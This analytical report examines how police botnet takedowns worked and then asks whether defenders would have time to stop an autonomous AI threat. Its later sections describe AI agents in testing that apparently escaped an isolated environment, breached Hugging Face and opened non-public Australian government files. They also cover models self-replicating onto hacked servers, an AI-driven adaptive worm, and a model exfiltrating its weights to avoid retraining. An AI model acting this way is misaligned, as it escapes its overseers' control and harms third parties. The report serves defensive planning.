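Qakbot had been the most common loader in 2023, accounting for 30 percent of those the security company ReliaQuest observed in the first seven months of the year (Dissent, 2023). *Ransomware gang QakBot resurfaces after Feds’ botnet takedown* (Dissent, 2023) also cites evidence that the gang kept attacking companies in August, while police were taking over the botnet.

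That evidence came from the security company Cisco Talos, whose researchers linked a phishing campaign to people involved with Qakbot. The campaign had begun early in August and continued after the takedown. Its emails delivered ransomware called Ransom Knight and a remote access tool. The researchers suspected that police had taken the servers that controlled the botnet but not the ones that sent the spam. In December 2023, three and a half months after the takedown, Microsoft reported a small phishing campaign that delivered a new version of Qakbot itself.

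In May 2025, the US Department of Justice announced charges against Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow, whom it called the leader of the Qakbot conspiracy. Prosecutors alleged that after the takedown he and his partners switched to "spam bombs", signing a company's employees up for so many newsletters that their inboxes became unusable, then posing as the IT department and offering to help. Employees who accepted gave them access to the network. According to the indictment, they were still doing this in January 2025, and used the Black Basta and Cactus ransomware.

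If the allegations are true, the group lost its botnet and much of its money in the takedown but stayed in business. Tricking employees one company at a time takes more work than running a botnet that supplies access to hundreds of thousands of computers, so the group probably had fewer victims to choose from. Nobody has published figures on how many companies it attacked before and after the takedown.

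The department also asked a court for permission to keep more than $24 million in cryptocurrency. That sum included what the FBI had taken in August 2023, which was worth $8.6 million then and had since risen in value. Gallyamov was not in American custody when the department announced the charges.

### Two studies of what happens after a takedown

The best measurements of a recent international takedown concern a different kind of crime, the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites known as booters sell these attacks, sometimes for a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two waves of police action against booters. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then in business.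 In May 2023 authorities seized 13 more domains.

The researchers combined several kinds of data:

- They hosted the page that replaced the seized sites, so they could record every visit to them until the end of July 2023.
- They estimated traffic to 94 booter domains from October 2022 to September 2023.
- They compared three collections of attack records, with 4.6 million, 9.8 million and 32.9 million entries, covering July 2021 to June 2023.
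- They read forum posts and more than 34,000 chat messages to find out how customers and operators reacted.

More than half of the sites seized in December came back, typically within one day, and all of those seized in May came back, typically within two days. The new sites looked like the old ones but drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. The December wave cut the worldwide volume of DDoS attacks by 20 to 40 percent, and the May wave had little measurable effect. Across all the data, the effect on attack volume lasted about six weeks at most.

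Attack volume recovered even though the returning sites had lost most of their visitors, so many customers had probably moved to other booters. The chats showed somewhat more success for the police, because some operators left the market and users felt less safe. The attack records end eight weeks after the second wave, too early to show whether these changes made a difference later. The researchers had worked with the police on the operation, which makes their modest estimate of its effect somewhat more credible.

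These numbers probably understate how long the effects of taking down a botnet like Emotet can last. A booter needs a website and some rented capacity, and its operator can replace a seized domain in an afternoon. Emotet's operators lost tens of thousands of infected computers and had to find new ones. StealC is much closer to a booter, because its customers can set up a new control server with the software they already have. In both kinds of crime, customers can switch to another supplier.

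An older study, *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021), looked at loaders directly. It followed Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre, three malware operations that authorities attacked in late 2015. It used records of 81.5 million downloads from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, taken on one day a week between October 2015 and September 2016. Each record identified the server the download came from and the program that had started it.

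All three criminal operations adapted instead of collapsing. Ife and colleagues observed displacement, in which criminals move their activity elsewhere, and defiance, in which they continue or increase it in response to enforcement. Dorkbot and Upatre also relied heavily on other droppers to reach new machines. Emotet's operators did the same with TrickBot six years later, and the earlier cases suggest that police should have expected it.

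The study is a better guide to how loaders respond to takedowns than to how long the effects last. Its data begin only seven weeks before the Upatre action and nine weeks before the Dorkbot action, and the first Dridex action started before the data begin, so there is little to compare the later months with. The data also cover only computers whose owners had security software and had agreed to share data, and these may be harder to infect than most.

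They also cite earlier work by Edwards and colleagues, who modelled the spam sent from different internet providers before and after takedowns. The effect of most takedowns had nearly disappeared after six weeks, about the same as for the booter takedowns. Operations in which police seized equipment had the best long-term results.

### Operation Endgame after May 2024

Endgame's organisers announced from the start that more actions would follow, so they seem to have expected their targets to recover. The participating police forces publish results on a shared website. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* and *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks* give most of the figures in the table.

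| Action days | Malware targeted | Servers | Domains | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 22 May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, HijackLoader, DanaBot, Trickbot, Warmcookie | About 300 | 650 | 20 international arrest warrants |
| 10 to 13 November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | One arrest, in Greece |
| 15 to 19 June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 | No arrests announced |
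| 9 to 11 November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | No arrests announced |

The May 2025 round was largely a response to malware groups recovering from earlier takedowns. According to Operation Endgame, the targets included successor groups that had re-emerged since the 2024 takedowns. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) records that Bumblebee and Trickbot had also been targets the year before, and that Qakbot was on the list 21 months after the FBI had taken over its botnet.

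Investigators also identified 37 suspects, many of them Russian citizens, and German authorities publicly named 18 alleged members of the Trickbot and Qakbot groups, according to ZDNet.de's *Endgame 2.0*. Russia does not extradite its own citizens, so many of the arrest warrants may never lead to an arrest, but they still make it risky for the suspects to travel.

The 2024 action had one clearly lasting result. Police seized a database of SmokeLoader's customers and used it to find some of the people who had bought access to infected computers. Five detentions and interrogations followed. Police still have their copy of the customer list even if criminals rent new servers, which they can do within hours.

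By November 2025 there were signs that the earlier rounds had led criminals to switch to other malware. Rhadamanthys had become one of the leading infostealers, programs that steal passwords and other data, since the previous round disrupted its competitors, according to a Shadowserver statement relayed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks* (2025). Rhadamanthys might have grown anyway, but its growth is what one would expect if customers switched suppliers. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* reported that DanaBot, a target in May, had resurfaced by November.

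Authorities named 19 malware families across the five rounds and targeted three of them, Bumblebee, Trickbot and StealC, twice. The BKA counts 17 families, along with 47 arrest warrants and more than €270 million seized or frozen since 2024, according to Presse Augsburg (2026). Police do not necessarily hold the frozen money. In June 2026, for example, authorities identified and flagged more than €41 million in cryptocurrency so that the suspects could not easily use it.

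### What the server counts include

Police announce the number of servers more prominently than any other figure, but it is easy to misread. News reports on the June 2026 takedowns often attributed Europol's 326 servers and 142 domains to StealC and Amadey alone, the two families announced on 24 June. Eurojust gives the same totals for SocGholish, StealC and Amadey together, and BKA's *Operation Endgame mit weiterem Erfolg* (2026) also counts more than 320 servers across all three.

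This very probably explains why Proofpoint's totals for StealC and Amadey alone were 30 servers and 76 domains lower than Europol's. The difference adds up to 106, exactly the combined number of servers and domains that police had announced for SocGholish six days earlier.

Microsoft's count is lower still, at just over 200 servers, domains and IP addresses. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft, Europol und BKA* (2026) attributes this to Microsoft counting only Amadey and StealC. That can't be the whole reason, because Proofpoint's figures for the same two families add up to 362. Microsoft probably counted only what its own team had identified and shut down. The Dutch police mentioned "more than a hundred" servers and domains for these two families, which may be their own share.

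Operation Endgame's November 2026 total has a smaller discrepancy, of one server. It announced 235 servers but lists 14 for Gootloader, 120 for CastleRAT and 102 for StealC, which adds up to 236. One server may have been used for two kinds of malware, or one of the figures may be wrong.

Sources differ on when police took down the StealC servers. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) describes that week's action as targeting 102 servers. But the Dutch police account in Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* says police had watched continuously for new StealC servers since June and had "by now" taken down 102 of them, 80 in Dutch actions. On that reading, 102 is a running total for five months, and Europol's total of 235 includes servers that had gone offline well before the action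 week.

The June count of 326 servers and the November count of 102 therefore do not show that StealC shrank. The June count includes servers for two other malware families, and the November count is of servers that StealC's users had set up since. Counts from different rounds are even harder to compare, because criminals can spread the same amount of work over many cheap servers or a few large ones. The count of 1,025 servers in November 2025 therefore does not show that that round was three times as effective as the one in June 2026.

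### StealC, hit twice in five months

The two StealC actions were less than five months apart. By June 2026, criminals had been able to buy StealC for almost three and a half years. The short gap could mean that police had become faster at preparing or that the June action had been incomplete, and the evidence supports both explanations.

StealC's operators adapted their infrastructure and started it up again after the June takedown, according to the BKA's account in Presse Augsburg. In that takedown, Microsoft used American court orders against StealC domains in the United States, while Shadowserver and its partners took over others elsewhere, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026). But customers still had the software for setting up new control servers, and police announced no arrest of the people who sold it.

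Microsoft also said in June that it had cut criminals off from more than 18,000 infected computers, as Help Net Security reported. It had linked Amadey and StealC to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because an infostealer can steal data in minutes and many of the 140,000 computers may no longer have been in contact with the criminals. Cutting off a computer also does not recover passwords that criminals have already copied.

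Police had a much easier start the second time because they already knew how StealC worked, had partners in place and were watching for new servers. The BKA and its partners found the new infrastructure, much of which ran at Virtualine/Omegatech, a "bulletproof" hosting company (one that tolerates criminal customers). Police in Frankfurt and the Netherlands shut the company down in late October, about two weeks before the action week. This probably did more damage than removing StealC's servers one at a time, because the company's customers also lost a host willing to take them.

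Still, five months is not a lead time in the sense used for Emotet, because the investigation was already open and the operators had known since June that police were after them. If police removed servers throughout the summer and autumn, the November action was closer to maintenance than to a second takedown. It shows how quickly police can find the new servers of a target they have kept watching. They could take far longer to find those of an unfamiliar target.

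### Does longer preparation give longer results?

If long preparation made results last, the operations with the longest lead times should have kept their targets down longest.

| Target | Known preparation | Time until it returned or police acted again |
|---|---|---|
| Emotet | 29 months, from the German start date | Under 10 months |
| Qakbot | At least 15 months of related FBI work | 3.5 months until a new version appeared |
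| Bumblebee and Trickbot, May 2024 | 17 to 40 months for Endgame as a whole | At most 12 months |
| StealC, June 2026 | At least 5 months | Under 5 months |
| Booters, December 2022 | Not public | About one day for sites that returned, about six weeks for attack volume |

The table gives the claim weak support. Emotet had a long preparation and a fairly long absence, and StealC had a short preparation and a short absence, but there are only a few cases, and the last column mixes different events. Qakbot's new version appeared in a small campaign, whereas Emotet came back as a working botnet. If Qakbot were counted as having returned only when it was a major loader again, its absence would be much longer than Emotet's.

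The length of an investigation is also a poor guide to the quality of the takedown. If Emotet's operators had moved their servers to the Netherlands six months earlier, the lead time might have been shorter and the result just as good. The lasting damage to Emotet came from police taking control of the infected computers, which they could do only because they had reached the main servers.

Arrests further complicate the comparison. Greek police arrested the main VenomRAT suspect a week before the November 2025 action, so if VenomRAT stays away, the cause could be the arrest rather than the action against its servers. Upatre may be an earlier example. In 2015, Russian authorities acted against the group behind Dyre, the malware that Upatre mostly installed, and their operation in Moscow coincided with a sudden worldwide fall in malicious downloads, according to Ife and colleagues. But an arrest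 does not always stop a group. Dridex continued after police arrested one of its operators that same year.

Police have been unable to arrest most suspects in these cases, and long preparation can't change that. An investigation may identify every member of a group in Russia and still leave all of them free to start again. Gootloader may become another test of that limit. Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* reports that Gootloader had a part in ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States, with losses of about $28.8 million. Dutch police were still investigating its main suspect when the action became public.

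Replacement malware can also make it harder to judge whether a takedown worked. If a loader stays down but its customers move to a competitor, the takedown has lasted, but crime may not have fallen. If the same people return with a new program, the old name disappears from the statistics and the takedown looks more successful than it was. According to prosecutors, Qakbot's alleged leader carried on without any botnet.

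Regular pressure may matter as much as preparation. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. According to research that Vu and colleagues cite, the number of attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, and the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. The effect of the much larger seizures of 2022 lasted only six weeks. But the advertisements discouraged new customers, and would hardly deter an experienced ransomware gang.

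Finally, police spend the longest preparing for action against large, well-organised groups, which also have the most money and skill to rebuild. Comparing takedowns by preparation time could therefore make long preparation look useless even if every extra month helped. To separate the effect of preparation from that of the target, researchers would need to compare similar malware services that police hit after very different amounts of preparation, using infection counts from before and after each takedown. StealC comes closest because police hit it twice, but nobody has yet published comparable counts for the months around each action.

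## Whether a new autonomous AI threat would leave time to prepare

Police found StealC's new servers quickly because they had kept watching for them. An autonomous AI threat, an AI system that attacks computer networks on its own, might give them no such head start. The botnet cases suggest a pessimistic argument:

1. Police could take over botnets like Emotet and Qakbot only because they had observed them for a long time.
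2. Nobody will have observed a new autonomous AI threat before it acts.
3. It could do serious harm, or move to other computers, before defenders had learned enough about it.
4. So a takedown of the same kind would come too late.

How strong this argument is depends largely on where the AI system is running and who controls those computers.

### How much observation a takedown needs

There is no known case among Emotet, Qakbot and the Endgame targets in which police started from nothing and succeeded within weeks.

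Still, observation is only part of the lead time. The Dutch work on Emotet took 18 months, but would have taken about 13 if investigators hadn't had to wait for its main servers to leave Russia. A team working alone would probably have needed more than 13 months, because American and German investigators had started earlier and shared what they knew with the Dutch.

Thirteen months would still be far too long to prepare for something that spreads in days. So the first premise holds for an AI system that resembles a botnet, even if the time spent waiting isn't counted. It doesn't hold for a system that its developer can switch off, because the developer doesn't need months of surveillance to find its own servers.

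### What defenders could know in advance

An AI agent consists mainly of a model and a harness, the software through which the model runs commands on a computer. Both can be familiar even if the attack is new. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run it. Researchers could run such an "open-weight" model in an isolated network and record how it looks for weaknesses, much as Proofpoint and IBM ran copies of StealC. Nobody could have tested Emotet's human operators this way, who decided when to change the malware or move a server.

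*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could break into a computer and install a working copy of a model there. The models that copied themselves and the harnesses they ran in are all publicly available. But the agents used several methods to move the model's files, and set up each copy with different folders and startup scripts. Someone who had studied one copy closely would have a good idea of what the next one might do, but couldn't find it simply by searching other computers for the same files.

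Defenders would also not know where a new system was running, and for Emotet this took the longest to find out. So the second premise is right about location but, at least for published models, wrong about behaviour.

Outsiders can learn less beforehand about a model whose weights are secret, but the developer has records of its training and tests. Those records may contain warnings. They did in a case from the summer of 2026, but the developer's staff did not understand them in time.

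### How long it took to notice the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gave the dates in a technical report on the incident:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training have reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this at around the same time |
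| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and switch it off |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
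| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and begins to contain them |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last known version of the models mainly responsible |

OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it began, and 55 days after the first of these warnings. It acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Hugging Face had discovered the break-in on its own, and the two companies found the connection only when they compared the stolen credentials each had identified.

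Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI's account. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore covered the attack but not the earlier alerts or the response.

Another incident went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent first got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it opened non-public files. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while checking for other organisations affected by its tests. The company emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days after the agent first got in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian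 PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

OpenAI was therefore unaware of the access for about eight weeks, and knew about it for almost four more before it told the Australian government. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said it spent the second period "validating and investigating the facts". Its email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took another five days to report the matter to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

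The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident that summer. On 28 July its security team detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine cyber test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The team could see the transfers because they came from its own network. People investigating an AI system on someone else's computers usually couldn't see such transfers.

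### Why an escaped system would be different

An AI system has escaped when its developer can no longer switch it off. That did not happen in either of the OpenAI cases, so they are weak evidence about how long it would take to find and stop an escaped system.

The company found the Medicare access because it had kept records of what its agents did and could check them weeks later. An escaped system's records, if any existed, would be on computers belonging to many different people. The agents in the Hugging Face case were trying to solve the test they had been given, according to OpenAI, and had no task that required them to keep running afterwards. A system that was trying to stay hidden could be much harder to find.

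Defenders could also find an escaped system sooner. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity and let the test continue because they knew it came from one of their own evaluations. A company that found an unknown program scanning its network would be less likely to let it continue. Part of the Medicare delay came from how OpenAI handled the discovery, and better procedures could have shortened that delay even if detection had not improved.

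The two cases are not a fair sample either, because we know about them only because somebody found and disclosed them. The comparison leaves out any incidents that nobody has noticed, which would have longer delays.

OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents, although it had its own records and Hugging Face's help. Investigators without the attacker's records would probably take longer to work out what they were dealing with, even if the victim noticed the break-in just as quickly.

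### An agent on its developer's servers

If the agent is still running on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it without anyone else's permission. Staff first have to identify which test or product it belongs to, where else the same model is running, and which passwords and keys it has collected. They also need to check whether it has left programs or accounts on other companies' systems, because these could remain after the agent has stopped.

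A developer shutting down an AI on its own machines needs almost none of the preparation behind a botnet takedown. It doesn't have to break into anything, obtain a court order, write a replacement file or coordinate raids in several countries. It can also act as soon as it is sure of the threat, because there is no operator abroad who might be warned.

Shutting down the models still isn't instant. OpenAI took three days after 20 July to report that it had shut down all work involving the responsible family of models, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. A shutdown also depends on one organisation noticing the problem and being willing to interrupt its own work. If it isn't willing, a government would need the power to make it stop, and somebody outside the company would need to know there was a reason to.

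### A copied model on rented computers

Suppose an agent has copied a model to a rented server and keeps renting more. The hosting companies can switch off the machines, and police can order them to do so or seize the hardware. Payment companies may be able to block the agent's payments. But first someone has to find the accounts, which is difficult because many ordinary customers also rent powerful computers and copy large AI models onto them.

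An investigator who found one such server would check who had paid for it, which addresses it had contacted and what identity the customer had given. These records might lead to a second hosting company and then a third. This resembles the search through Emotet's layers of servers, except that a cooperative company can hand over the records at each step, so police don't have to hack in.

The search could take a month by the formal route, though, if three companies in a row each used the full ten days allowed under an ordinary American warrant or the EU's new production orders. It could take a day under the EU's eight-hour emergency deadline, but that applies only to threats to life, safety or critical infrastructure. A company could also hand over the records before its deadline, and it wouldn't need an order to shut down a customer who had broken its rules.

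Police could have the computers switched off, so they would not need a replacement file or the system's encryption keys. They would also not have to search the computers of innocent owners. They would still have to act against all the copies at about the same time, because a surviving copy could rent new machines. Some hosts would refuse to help, as the one that housed much of StealC's new infrastructure did, or would be in countries that don't answer requests.

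The developer of an open-weight model could do little, because it has no control over copies that other people have downloaded. A company whose secret model had been stolen could tell investigators more about how the model behaves, but it couldn't turn off the stolen copy.

### A system spread over compromised machines

The hardest case is a system that breaks into computers and runs on them without paying. To test whether this would work, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026) built a worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks use. Their worm used an open-weight model to examine each new target and write an attack for it.

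The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common weaknesses. On average it gained a high level of control over about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20. It also read published security advisories while it was running and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Defenders who publish a warning about such a worm might therefore give it useful information.

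The model needs a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing. The worm put a copy of the model on each machine it controlled that had a suitable GPU, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to those models. Guan and colleagues point out that the worm has no single point of control that defenders could remove to stop it. But the copies on weaker machines couldn't plan without access to a GPU machine, so defenders could disable many of them by removing a much smaller number of GPU machines, if they did so before the worm took over replacements.

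No single group could stop a worm like this. Owners can clean their own machines, network companies can block traffic, and police can get warrants to change software on victims' computers, but they would all first have to know which machines were infected and how the copies communicated. Whether they could find this out is the least certain part, because an AI worm might have neither a central update that police could replace, as Emotet had, nor fixed communication rules that CrowdStrike could learn, as Sality had.

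| Step in a botnet takedown | On the developer's servers | On rented computers | On compromised machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert access to control servers | Not needed | Not needed if hosts cooperate | Perhaps impossible, if there are none |
| Finding the machines | In the developer's own records | In the records of several companies | On many strangers' networks |
| Encryption keys | Not needed | Not needed | Needed to send it commands, if it accepts any |
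| Court orders | Not needed for the developer's own machines | Needed where hosts won't act voluntarily | Needed to change victims' software |
| Replacement file | Not needed | Not needed | Needed unless owners clean the machines |
| Acting at the same moment | Within one company | Across companies and countries | Across all the networks involved |

The lead-time argument is therefore weakest for the kind of incident that happened in 2026, and strongest for a kind that researchers have so far built only in isolation.

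### From rogue replication to working copies

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the rogue replication threat model. Air and colleagues at the American group Palisade Research say it treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. They also describe how AI companies' own rules came to give this threat less weight. Anthropic at first listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category that no longer delays a model's release.

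Meanwhile, models were getting better at the skills a system would need to copy itself. AISI had developed 20 tests of these skills, such as obtaining a model's weights or renting a server. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

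AISI added that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tests are simplified and measure each skill separately, whereas a real system would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. The best models were good at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but much weaker at copying themselves to a new computer and keeping their access to it. AISI had seen no model try to copy itself without being told to.

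Other researchers have produced something close to this under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which the model Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials. The researchers had first trained the model on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5 percent.

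AISI's caveat applied to models released up to October 2025, and by May 2026 part of it was out of date. Air and colleagues joined the steps together. Their agents had to find a weakness in a website, use it to take control of the server, copy a model there and get the copy to answer questions. These were some of the results, leaving out runs in which a model refused the task:

| Model that did the work | Model it copied | Runs that ended with a working copy |
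|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they could not copy themselves and copied an open-weight model instead. The Opus 4.6 result therefore shows how well a very capable attacker can install someone else's model, not how well a very capable model can escape.

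Air and colleagues also let Qwen3.6-27B spread along a chain of rented machines on three continents. From one starting instruction, it broke into three servers, each with a different weakness, with each new copy attacking the next server. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, a little under an hour per server.

The targets were easy because each had a simple weakness, had no firewall or monitoring, and kept its login details where the agent could find them, which real websites rarely do. The agents also received the target server's address. Air and colleagues didn't test whether agents could find suitable servers on the open internet, which they think would probably be the main obstacle. AISI's doubts about whether this would work in the real world therefore remain, but its doubts about the later steps now look much weaker.

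### Whether copies would multiply faster than people remove them

An AI system that can copy itself doesn't necessarily spread. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reported the researchers' concern that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if working copies already existed elsewhere. That is true, but the number of copies grows only if each one makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. If every copy makes one attempt an hour, that number is easy to calculate:

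new copies per copy = hours before removal × chance that an attempt succeeds

The number of copies grows if this number is above one, and the system eventually dies out if it is below one. Air and colleagues found that each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so one attempt an hour is a reasonable rate for their experiment. They also cite a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant that companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

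| Chance of success per attempt | Removed after 3 hours | Removed after 1 day | Removed after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, as for Qwen3.6-27B | 1.0 | 7.9 | 79 |
| 6%, as for the weakest results in later steps of the chain tests | 0.2 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 0.1%, an invented figure for well-defended targets | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The numbers in the top right are too high for the real world. They depend on an unlimited supply of equally easy targets and on each attempt being independent, although an agent that has failed against a server ten times may well fail the eleventh time too. The numbers in the bottom row may be too low, since a system could choose the weakest targets it found. The table still shows that the third premise depends on how easy the targets are and how quickly defenders respond. Against easy targets, defenders who need ten days would lose control of the situation, while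 those who need three hours might not. Against well-defended targets, even a ten-day response could be fast enough.

Against a system that copies itself, removing individual machines within hours could matter more than having the complete map a botnet takedown needs. This approach doesn't work against a normal botnet because the operators can infect more machines from the centre.

The AI worm in the experiment reached about 20 machines in seven days, on a small network where it would soon have run out of targets. WannaCry, an ordinary worm, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. An AI worm may therefore spread much more slowly than the fastest existing malware, at least at first, but it could be harder to stop by repairing one flaw.

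An autonomous AI can do some damage without copying itself. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. An investigation like those behind the botnet takedowns would barely have started by then.

### Computing power, money and reliability

Botnet operators can run their malware on almost any office computer, but Qwen3.5-122B needs two expensive GPUs and about 119 gigabytes of files. Copying those files takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. An administrator could notice large transfers, busy GPUs or new AI software on a server, although these look normal in a company that works with AI. Few servers on the public internet have suitable GPUs, which greatly limits where the system can spread.

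The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs only a single GPU, and according to Air and colleagues it already runs on consumer-grade hardware, which weakens the constraint. But the most capable models still need far more hardware, so a system that could run almost anywhere would probably not be the most dangerous one. The strongest systems would have to stay in large data centres, where there are fewer machines to search and the owners have a reason to check who is using them.

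An autonomous AI would need little money to run one copy of itself. Air and colleagues estimate that renting one suitable GPU costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 a month. The roughly $48,000 that Qakbot's operators apparently received from one ransom in 2021 would pay for that GPU for about three to five and a half years. But a thousand copies would cost around $1 million a month, so the AI would need a steady income to run that many.

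It would also need a way to pay. In AISI's first results, published in 2025, models were good at choosing and renting servers and at handling cryptocurrency, and had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at the identity checks that banks and other financial companies use, and AISI concluded that they would have great difficulty using the ordinary financial system without human helpers. Newer models may do better, and a system that runs on stolen computers avoids the problem.

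Critics of the argument could raise reliability as their strongest objection. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 percent of its runs but produced a working copy in only 19 percent. In tests of a chain of servers, the rate of working copies fell to 9 percent for the second server and 6 percent for the third. If every copy had one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would reach the third server. A real system could keep trying, but each failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice it. Common causes of failure were timeouts during file transfers and the model running out of room for the text it was working with, and better software could probably fix both.

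For years, Emotet's developers repaired mistakes, rented new servers and adapted to new defences. No experiment has shown an AI system doing this for months without help. The worm ran for a week, and Air and colleagues stopped their chain after three servers.

A person could remove many of these constraints by lending the system an identity, paying its bills or repairing it when it broke. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that criminals using AI agents were a bigger concern than AI running out of control on its own. They may be right, since criminals already have stolen money and hosting providers that tolerate them. But a human helper would leave a trail of payments, accounts and messages. Police could then use the methods that worked against Qakbot, which the FBI got into through its administrators' computers.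 A system without helpers would leave fewer such traces, but it would have to solve all these problems itself.

### When a takedown would be too late

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Emotet had been spreading for about seven years when police took it over, and Qakbot for about fifteen. Both takedowns came too late for people who had already lost money, but they still spared others. Taking down an AI system after a month could also spare some people.

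A takedown would come too late if the system had done something irreversible in its first days, such as shutting down a hospital's computers during an emergency. That risk depends on what the system can reach on the day it starts, which skill in tracing servers afterwards would not change. A takedown could also fail if so many copies existed by then that people could no longer remove them faster than new ones appeared. That depends on how many easy targets have enough computing power, which nobody has measured.

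## Standing preparation that could replace the lead time

Emotet's investigators did most of their work after they had a target, but some of that work didn't depend on the target, and defenders could do it in advance. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's readiness, takes this idea from fields such as counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take or when they will come.

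| Task | What defenders could have ready | What they can learn only once the system is active | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Records of normal network traffic, studies of published models | Which machines the system uses and what it is trying to do | Network companies, researchers |
| Access | A procedure for isolating a server or stopping a model | Which accounts, passwords and keys the system holds | Hosting companies, AI developers |
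| Authority | Draft applications, judges on call, emergency powers | The facts that justify using them | Prosecutors, courts, lawmakers |
| Delivery | Tested software that stops a model and saves evidence | Changes for an unfamiliar system | Police, security companies |
| Timing | Contact lists and rehearsed plans | The list of machines to act against | Police, governments |

Finding the right machines took the longest for Emotet. Preparation can shorten that search for an AI system but can't replace it, because nobody can find the system's machines before it starts using them, or know in advance which passwords it will steal or what instructions it will follow.

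### Monitoring networks and warning victims

Shadowserver already sends network owners free daily reports about threats on their networks. After the Qakbot takedown, it began turning data from the operation into a special report for them and for national computer emergency teams. Police therefore didn't have to build a new system to reach the owners of hundreds of thousands of computers. The same channel could carry warnings about an AI system, as long as someone had a list of affected addresses.

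A warning helps only if someone acts on it, and the Dutch clearing house AbuseHUB offers some evidence on this. Nine internet providers set it up with the national research network and the body that runs the .nl domain. It collects reports of infected machines and passes them to the provider whose customers are affected. Its members serve more than 90 percent of the Dutch broadband market, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs helped pay for its development.

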